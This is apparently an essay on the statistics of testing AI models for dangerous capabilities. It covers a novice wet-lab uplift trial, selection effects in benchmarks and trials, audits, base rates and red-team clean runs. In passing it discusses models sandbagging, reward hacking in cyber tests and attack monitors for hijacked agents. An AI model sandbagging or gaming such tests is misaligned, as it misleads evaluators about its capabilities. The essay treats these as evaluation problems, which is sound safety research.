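A null result is informative only if the trial had enough power, meaning a high probability of detecting an effect large enough to worry about. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting such a gap. But the tasks proved much harder than pilot testing and expert advice had suggested, and the internet group's success rate was only about a third of what was expected.

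Rare successes make comparisons much harder. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with a model. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation is:

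n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0044 ≈ 320

A trial designed to detect a doubling would therefore have needed about 640 people in total, more than four times as many as took part. With groups of 76 and 77 people, the same method gives a power of only about 28%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the models and so has somewhat more power. They calculated that it would have detected a doubling of the odds 36% of the time and a tripling 73%.

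The confidence interval for the risk ratio is so wide that the models may have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters, and we can't tell from the trial which is closer to the truth.

The interval for the difference in success rates, however, runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to about 7 points higher. This excludes the 22-point gap that Hong and colleagues had expected. Their expected ratio of 2.15 is still inside the interval for the risk ratio, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds fewer than 7 points. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if a large effect means 15 or 20 extra successes for every 100 people, but not if it means a doubling of the number of novices who could do the work, which would matter a great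 deal if many people were trying.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This estimate uses more successes than the main analysis, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. Success on one typical task also matters less to an attacker than success on the whole sequence. For the whole sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

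Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. The trial provides fair evidence that mid-2025 models modestly helped novices with parts of the work, but very little evidence about whether they helped with the whole sequence.

### Where the models gave wrong advice

The group with models fell behind only at the last step in assembling DNA. This could be because the work depends on manual skill, which people can't easily learn from text, or because the models gave bad advice. The two explanations lead to very different expectations for newer models, because better advice would do little for someone who lacks the manual skill.

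In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They focused on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to combine.

This step had looked easy in the original analysis. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those seemed to have requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so the difficulty seemed to begin with the lab work. But many participants had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination, and another four had chosen the right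 pieces but the wrong assembly method.

That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of the original 56, but 41% of these 29. Manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 41% may also overstate the success rate for all participants, because those who spotted a model's mistakes were probably more careful in their laboratory work too.

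Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would rapidly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". However, the counts above don't show how much the wrong advice reduced uplift, because they cover only the group with models. People in the internet group also had to choose pieces of DNA, without a model's advice, so one would have to compare how often each group chose wrongly.

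Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and cope better with poorly written prompts. By a rough calculation, if such improvements had led all 60 people who requested materials to use the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA correctly instead of 12. But only four of those 12 also completed the other two core tasks, so the gain for the whole sequence could be much smaller.

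The reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the 2025 null result to newer models, but it is weaker evidence that newer models would have a large effect. Experts' ratings of whether advice is correct are another surrogate endpoint, and a new trial would have to show that novices can carry out the advice.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

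| | Success with only the internet | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance. Experts may forget how hard a task was before they learned it. This is a problem for safety testing more generally, because developers often ask experts to judge what a novice could do with a model's answer, or to set the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

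The result led 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey to lower their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Nine raised their estimate and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems about right for a trial with so few successes. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of a group with models would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared, so they couldn't take into account how many failures had begun with a wrong choice at the computer.

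### Control groups, blinding and unskilled users

Even a much larger trial could underestimate a model's effect, because some people in the control group may use AI despite the rules. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% succeed with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the group given one, 15% of the control group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 15 points instead of 20.

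Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices it provided and on its network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it. Zhang and colleagues recorded what participants did on their own platform but couldn't see what they did elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most of the people answering written questions worked on site, for hourly pay that didn't depend on their scores.

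Keeping AI away from a control group is also becoming harder as search engines build it into their results. OpenAI's High threshold is defined relative to the tools of 2021. Researchers can no longer recreate that baseline just by blocking chatbots, because many ordinary web pages now contain AI-written text.

In a drug trial, the control group can take a placebo so that nobody knows who is getting the real drug, but no placebo exists for a chatbot. People who know they have been denied the chatbot may try less hard, which would exaggerate uplift, or they may try harder to prove that they don't need it. In Active Site's trial, the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, which is some reassurance.

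Researchers can at least blind the people who measure the results. Active Site mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. This mattered when Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on the virus task after the trial had ended. The change was sensible because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of one material. But if they had known which samples came from which group, readers would have had reason to wonder whether the new standard favoured one group.

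Unskilled use of the models probably matters more. A researcher who helped to run Active Site's trial wrote in a post for METR that a trial measures what a model and a person can do together. The participant is in effect part of the harness, and an unskilled participant may hide what the model can do. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those given models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong with an experiment. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

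If lack of practice were the main problem, the heaviest users would probably have done best. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. But people may use a model heavily because they are stuck, so the comparison can't show whether better training would have helped. A future trial could test this by randomly assigning some participants to several weeks of training with the models. That group's results would be more relevant to the threat, because a determined attacker would have time to practise.

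### Safe tasks and late results

Researchers have to use safe tasks, which differ from an attack in more than the choice of virus. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment without attracting attention and combine all the steps. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could carry out an attack.

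The effect of the safe tasks on the measured uplift is less clear. A model might be especially useful for planning and finding suppliers, which the trial left out. But it might make no difference if an attacker couldn't get the materials. The models also ran without the filters developers normally use to block dangerous biological content, so the results don't describe what the public could get from them.

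Even a well-run trial can lag behind new models. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The results appeared six months later, and the analysis of the models' mistakes nine months after that.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their criteria, 44% of the findings had expired and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings concerned mistakes that newer models no longer make. They didn't repeat any laboratory trials, but a null result that partly reflects models' mistakes looks like the kind of finding that expires.

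The control group's results should stay useful for longer, since they don't depend on which models were available. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how often novices would succeed with only the internet, and the observed rate of 6.6% is a useful starting point for planning a larger trial. But comparing a new group using 2026 models with the old control group would be unreliable, because the participants, instructions and internet would all differ, and people wouldn't have been randomly assigned to the two groups.

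The researcher writing for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any model's release, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and the researcher puts the cost of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so money isn't the main obstacle. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder, and Active Site's took four of them more than a year. The plan also wouldn't suit models with published weights, whose safeguards a developer can't strengthen later.

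Existing guidelines for medical trials cover much of what these studies need. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT 2025, a standard for reporting randomised trials. They registered their main outcome in advance and finished their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Trials of AI should also report details that have no equivalent in a drug trial, such as which model versions participants could use on which dates, whether safeguards were active, and how much practice participants had.

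### Whether novices are the right people to test

One objection to this work is that novices are the wrong people to study. A serious attacker might well have scientific training or recruit somebody who does. A novice often can't tell when a model is wrong, whereas a trained biologist could discard bad advice, ask better questions and use good advice at once. If models help experts more than novices, a trial with novices could find almost no effect while the real danger increased. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise may explain why scientists have worked successfully with AI on research while their own participants struggled.

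One of the main fears about AI is that it will help novices. There are far more novices than virologists, so even a small increase in novices' success rate could make many more people capable. A trial with novices is therefore the right test for OpenAI's High threshold.

The reply succeeds for that threshold but not for the Critical one, which partly concerns help for experts. A null result among undergraduates is almost no evidence of how much a model would help experts. The post for METR calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though it concedes that these will be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight because it could produce something dangerous.

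Experts also vary widely in ability. Random assignment would prevent this from favouring either group on average, but the variation would make a real effect harder to detect. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting experts at similar career stages, or by having each expert do some tasks with a model and others without one, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices.

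## Selection effects in tasks, people, models and reports

A trial with experts would need people willing to do some of their work without a model, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises from how tasks, people, models or results came to be included in a study. Collecting more of the same data doesn't remove it. If everyone who relies heavily on AI declines to take part, a trial of 1,000 other experts will still reveal little about them. But testers can often work out whether a selection effect raises or lowers a result, even when they can't measure its size.

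### Which tasks end up in a test

Testers choose tasks they can run, and these are far from a random sample of what an attacker would have to do.

| Reason for choosing a task | Likely effect on the score, compared with real work |
|---|---|
| It is short | Raises it, because the model has fewer chances to make a mistake it can't undo |
| A program can score it | Probably raises it, because developers can easily train models on similar tasks |
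| It is public | Raises it, because the model may have seen the solution in training |
| It is safe | Unclear, because nobody can run the dangerous version for comparison |
| Earlier models failed it | Lowers the scores of those earlier models |

When METR (2026) changed the set of tasks behind its time horizons in January, its estimates for the same models changed. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict criteria for choosing them. The doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the margin of error of the old estimate. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the choice of models may explain part of this change.

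### Filtering on a model's failures

Benchmark developers often try candidate questions on the best current model and drop the ones it gets right. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it biases comparisons against the model they used as the filter.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. Model A always answers 400 of them correctly, always fails another 400, and has an even chance on the remaining 200, so its true score is 50%. The developers run it once and drop every question it gets right. That leaves the 400 it always fails and about 100 on which it was unlucky. If the developers run model A again on these roughly 500 questions, it will get about 50 right, or 10%.

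Model B is equally good overall, but its strengths are unrelated to model A's, so it will score 50% on the same questions and look five times as good. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gap would usually be smaller. Even so, any model that wasn't used as the filter has an advantage. This includes model A's successor, so its improvement over model A will look larger than it is.

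Choosing tasks because models fail them also gives people an advantage in comparisons with those models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, criticises benchmarks such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam for this bias.

Filtering questions can also lower people's scores. SecureBio dropped questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that non-experts could answer with web searches, so novices who have only the internet are guaranteed a low score. The uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured on this test was therefore probably larger than it would have been on a random sample of virology problems.

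### Clear cases and borderline ones

The choice of cases also affects how accurate a test appears to be. Medical researchers often try a new test on patients who are obviously ill and volunteers who are obviously healthy. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if the patients and the healthy volunteers aren't varied enough. They argued that avoiding this and related mistakes might have prevented doctors' early optimism about two tests that later disappointed them, including the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer.

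This problem became known as spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when a measurement passes a cut-off. A small measurement error changes the diagnosis only for people near the cut-off. A study that includes few such people will therefore overestimate the test's sensitivity for people outside the study who might take it.

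Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They compared several COVID-19 antibody tests with a more laborious laboratory method, using blood samples from 856 residents of a German county. When they excluded the 241 samples with intermediate results, the sensitivity of the four main tests rose by between 2 and 10 percentage points, and one test reached 100%. These inflated figures were close to the ones the manufacturers had published.

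Dangerous capabilities are also a matter of degree. Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it would succeed at more than half of all tasks of a certain kind, and that a test flags any model that completes at least 10 out of 20. The test will flag a model with a true success rate of 80% more than 99.9% of the time, but will flag a model with a rate of 55%, which is also dangerous by this definition, only about 75% of the time. A developer who had checked the test only on the stronger model would overestimate how reliably it catches borderline models.

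In their sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues left out models that hid only a little of their ability, to keep the reference labels reliable. A method that did well in the game might do worse on those models.

### How METR times people

To calculate a time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

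Estimating task length from successful attempts alone tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four skilled people try a task. Two finish, in four and nine hours, and the other two give up after ten. The recorded length, taken as the geometric mean of the successful times, will be six hours, even though half the group had not finished after ten. A model that completes this task gets credit for six hours of work, which is probably too little.

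Counting the failures would be difficult, though, because people fail for different reasons. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its data on how often people succeeded, on the grounds that participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. Some may have given up out of boredom rather than because they were stuck.

The participants' lack of background knowledge has the opposite effect on the estimates. They are skilled, but they are outsiders to each task and may spend hours learning what a regular employee already knows. METR therefore thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. A model that completes a six-hour task might save an experienced employee only two hours. The outsider's time may be the better comparison for cyberattacks, since attackers often start with little knowledge of the network they attack.

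Nobody knows whether these two biases are of similar size. METR also often lacks measured human times for its longest tasks. In January 2026, it had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. In the previous set, it had them for 6 of 14 such tasks.

This matters most for the strongest models. They complete nearly all the short tasks, so their time horizons depend heavily on the long ones. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be closer to six, and adding more estimated tasks won't correct the error. METR's margins of error don't cover this possibility. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, but it calculated the interval by resampling the tasks and the model's runs. An error shared by all the human times would shift the whole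 interval.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The thresholds for automated AI research partly concern how much a model speeds up skilled people, so trials of programmers' productivity are relevant. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval from 2% to 39% longer). It started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that selection effects had made the results unreliable (METR, 2026).

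The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, who worked on more than 800 tasks from their own projects. They described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. For the returning developers, AI cut the time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

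Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Random assignment couldn't correct for this, because it happened after the developers had chosen their tasks.

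Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six and cuts the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps, the trial will find no saving.

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the real benefit. This seems right, though METR caused part of the problem by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50, since a developer might agree to work without AI for the higher rate. In addition, one developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and some who used AI agents worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken. METR believes that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the new data "only very weak evidence"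 for how much more.

This problem will get worse as models improve, because the people who benefit most from them will be the least willing to give them up for a trial. If those people decline to take part, the trial could show a small effect even though the real one is large.

### Checking only some of the results

Selection can also occur after a test, when people choose which results to check. In partial verification, they compare only some results with the reference standard, and the results themselves influence that choice. Begg and Greenes analysed this problem in medicine in 1983.

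Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, and 200 of the scans are positive. Doctors biopsy all 200 patients and find that 120 have the disease. They also biopsy 80 of the 800 patients with negative scans and find 4 more cases. The scan seems to have detected 120 of 124 cases, a sensitivity of 97%. But if 4 of those 80 patients have the disease, about 40 of all 800 probably do. The scan has then detected 120 of 160 cases, a sensitivity of 75%.

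Begg and Greenes proposed this correction. It works if the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the corrected estimate can be biased if other information about the patients also influenced that choice. For example, if doctors had picked the 80 patients because they looked ill, the correction would exaggerate the number of missed cases.

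Audits of AI benchmarks are often subject to selection effects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and each solution is checked by running a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was tests that required a particular way of writing the solution when others would have worked. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 had not solved consistently, the 59.4% figure may not apply to the full benchmark.

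The rate of 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems, because models are more likely to fail problems with unfair tests. The audit establishes that about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

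An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since those turn failures into passes, and it can miss passes that come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included memorized details of the later software release.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro had a similar limitation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only these got a thorough review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken in one review, and software engineers judged 249 broken in another. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken assumes that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound. If 10% of those were broken too, the share broken by the engineers' count would rise from 34% to 40%.

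### A review that can only lower the score

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks from a cyber test and passes 100 times, a success rate of 10%. The testers worry about reward hacking, so they read the records of all 100 passes. They find that the model cheated in 10 of them and count those as failures. The success rate falls to 90 out of 1,000, or 9%.

The testers now review a random sample of 100 of the 900 original failures, which nobody has looked at yet, and find that 20 were attempts at broken tasks that no model could have passed. If the same is true of 20% of all the failures, 180 attempts should not count. The success rate is then 90 out of 820, or 11%, which is higher than it was before any checks.

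Because the sample is small, the share of failures due to broken tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. This would put the success rate between about 10.2% and 12.2%, above the original 10%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, reviewing only the passes would have made the model look safer than it was.

### Old models in new papers

An accurate result can mislead readers about current AI if it comes from an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is in academic research. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They compared the models using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

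Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. In about half of the abstracts, the conclusions were still about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

There is good evidence that researchers usually test models behind the frontier, but the size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a year and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers with a stated date that could be scored, it was 3.52. But those papers are also a selected group, since medical papers gave a date much more often than coding papers.

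Testing older models will usually make AI look less capable than it is. In an audit of academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant link between reaching negative conclusions about AI and testing weaker models. They didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. The audit doesn't cover developers' own tests, which normally use the newest model, so it is most relevant to officials and journalists who rely on published research to judge what AI can do.

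### The version tested and the runs reported

A model's name may not identify what the testers used. Many papers in the audit listed only "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. Outside testers often receive a pre-release version, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. If the developer keeps training the model after the tests, the released version may be more capable than reported. If the developer adds refusals or filters instead, ordinary users may get less help than the testers did.

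The testers' software can also affect results. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new testing systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in the old system and 164 in the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Chance could explain much of these differences, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in the old system.

Developers can also choose which runs to publish. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the developer runs the test five times. On average, the best run will score about 56% and the worst about 44%. The developer might be tempted to publish the first figure to advertise the model's skill, or the second to show that the model falls below a safety threshold of 50%. A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability is more cautious if it reports the highest score, as OpenAI did when it tested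 two versions of Astra on biology. Readers still need to know how many runs there were, because the best of 50 will usually be higher than the best of five by luck alone.

### Pre-registration, random samples and reweighting

Pre-registration makes this kind of choice harder to hide. Before seeing the data, researchers publish which models they will test, which runs will count and how they will analyse them. Gringras and Salahshoor did this for their audit, and their plan also specified which results would count against their claims. They later changed some methods, such as by switching to a cheaper language model to read the papers, but they listed the changes so readers could judge them. Developers could do the same for dangerous-capability tests, or lodge the plan with an outside body if publishing it would reveal too much. But pre-registration can't make a biased set of tasks or people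 representative.

Random samples are the best remedy for partial verification, and they often take little work. OpenAI could have checked its estimate for SWE-bench Pro by having the engineers review a random 50 of the unflagged tasks. Random samples are much less useful for finding rare events. If one in every 1,000 of a model's failures is deliberate, a random sample of 100 failures has about a 90% chance of containing no deliberate ones. Testers should therefore also review results that look suspicious.

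Einhauser and colleagues used reweighting because their laboratory method took too much work to run on all 4,185 people in the original study. They ran it on nearly everyone who had tested positive on any of three antibody tests, but on only 426 of the 3,753 people who had tested negative on all three. In the analysis, each of those 426 counted as about nine people. Testers of AI models could similarly review every pass and one in nine failures, and count each reviewed failure nine times.

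This requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The tasks that developers withheld from METR's trial had no chance of entering it, so weighting the other tasks cannot correct for their absence. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. This would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need more people to detect the same effect. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would prevent withholding, but the results would depend on how METR chose the tasks.

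## Base rates and the weight of a clean result

A test with representative tasks and a perfect answer key can still mislead a developer who ignores how likely the model was to have the capability before the test. The same negative result can be almost conclusive for a model that was unlikely to have the capability and only mildly reassuring for one that was likely to have it.

### Models, responses and users

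Discussions of dangerous AI involve at least three base rates. One is the share of models that have a capability. Another is the share of a model's responses that are harmful, which depends on the prompts, how often the model refuses, and what it can do. A third is the share of users who would misuse the model.

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages a day, and one in 100,000 comes from someone seeking to cause serious harm. If the model gives a harmful response to one in 1,000 of these malicious messages, it produces 10 harmful responses a day. These responses matter only if the model is capable enough to give instructions that work.

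Confusing these rates leads to bad arguments. The rarity of malicious users is not evidence that a model lacks a capability. A run of 10,000 harmless responses isn't evidence of that either if the model refused the dangerous requests.

### How far to trust a positive or negative result

The positive predictive value of a test is the share of its positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of its negative results that are correct. Both depend on the base rate. If 50 out of 1,000 models have a capability, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 40 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 positive results, or about 30%, would be correct. Of the 865 models it cleared, 855 would lack the capability, so about 99% of its negative results would be correct.

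Here are the results for the same test at higher base rates:

| Models with the capability | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% (40 of 135) | 99% (855 of 865) |
| 20% | 67% (160 of 240) | 95% (720 of 760) |
| 50% | 89% (400 of 450) | 82% (450 of 550) |
| 80% | 97% (640 of 660) | 53% (180 of 340) |

As models improve, more of them will have any given capability, so a negative result from the same test becomes less reassuring. If a developer has used a test for years and never known it to miss a capability, that could be mostly because its earlier models were weak.

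This assumes that the test's accuracy stays the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable, though it notes that in practice they can vary with how common a disease is. With AI models, sensitivity might rise because stronger models are further above the cut-off and easier to detect, or fall because they are better at sandbagging. If it rose to 95%, a negative result at a base rate of 50% would be right about 95% of the time instead of 82%, but a developer would need evidence of such a rise before relying on it.

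A developer usually has to judge a single model, so the base rate becomes a prior probability, which is how likely the developer thought it was before the test that the model had the capability. The developer might base this estimate on the results of the model's predecessor. People will disagree about the prior, so it helps to report the strength of the evidence separately.

The likelihood ratio does this. It is how much more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. For the test above, the ratio for a positive result is 0.80 / 0.10, or 8, and the ratio for a negative result is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. To update a prior, convert it to odds and multiply:

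odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If the prior is 50%, the odds are 1, and a negative result lowers them to 0.22, a probability of 18%. If the prior is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and the same result lowers the probability to about 1%. By the conventions in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a negative result is convincing evidence if its likelihood ratio is below 0.1 and strong evidence if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, so this test's ratio of 0.22 falls just short of strong.

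The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn by flagging suspicious users. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence by people awaiting trial, calculates that at a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right even half the time. If one user in 10,000 intended serious misuse, a flag would need a ratio of about 10,000 to be right that often.

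Monitors that look for attacks on AI agents have a similar problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) therefore reports their precision (positive predictive value) at attack rates from 1% to 10%. If a monitor were as accurate as the test above, 47% of its alarms would be correct at an attack rate of 10%, but only 7% at a rate of 1%.

### The evidence in a clean run

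Many safety tests send a model hundreds of prompts and count the harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much it should reassure us if the count is zero. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

Let q₁ be the probability that one trial detects harm if the model's risk is elevated, and q₀ the probability if its risk is acceptable. Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control. A single trial comes out clean with probability 1 − q₁ if the risk is elevated and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. For n independent trials, the probabilities multiply:

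probability of a clean run if risk is elevated = (1 − q₁)ⁿ

probability of a clean run if risk is acceptable = (1 − q₀)ⁿ

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean run:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a risky model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to none of them, the likelihood ratio for risky versus acceptable is (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability that the model is risky only from 50% to about 44%.

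If the rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.07 and the probability would fall from 50% to about 7%. A clean run is strong evidence only if harm would have been common. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the argument is sound for common harms.

In one of Kaur's comparisons, which assumes a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one harmful response. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. At that rate, a risky model would average about five harmful responses and an acceptable one between two and three. This reasoning applies only to how often a model causes harm, not to whether it can.

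### The rule of three

A clean run also sets an upper limit on the harm rate, and this calculation needs no prior probability. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 520 clean prompts, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about one response in 174. The result excludes higher rates with 95% confidence but is compatible with any lower rate.

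Drug regulators use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms as well as how many patients they studied. In AI tests, the true limit is higher than 3/n if the grader misses some harmful responses.

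A model within the 0.57% limit can still do a great deal of harm. A model that responds harmfully to one in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. The table uses Kaur's figures to show how quickly the required number of prompts grows as harmful responses become rarer. The last column again compares a risky model with one that is half as harmful.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a clean run to cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold |
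|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
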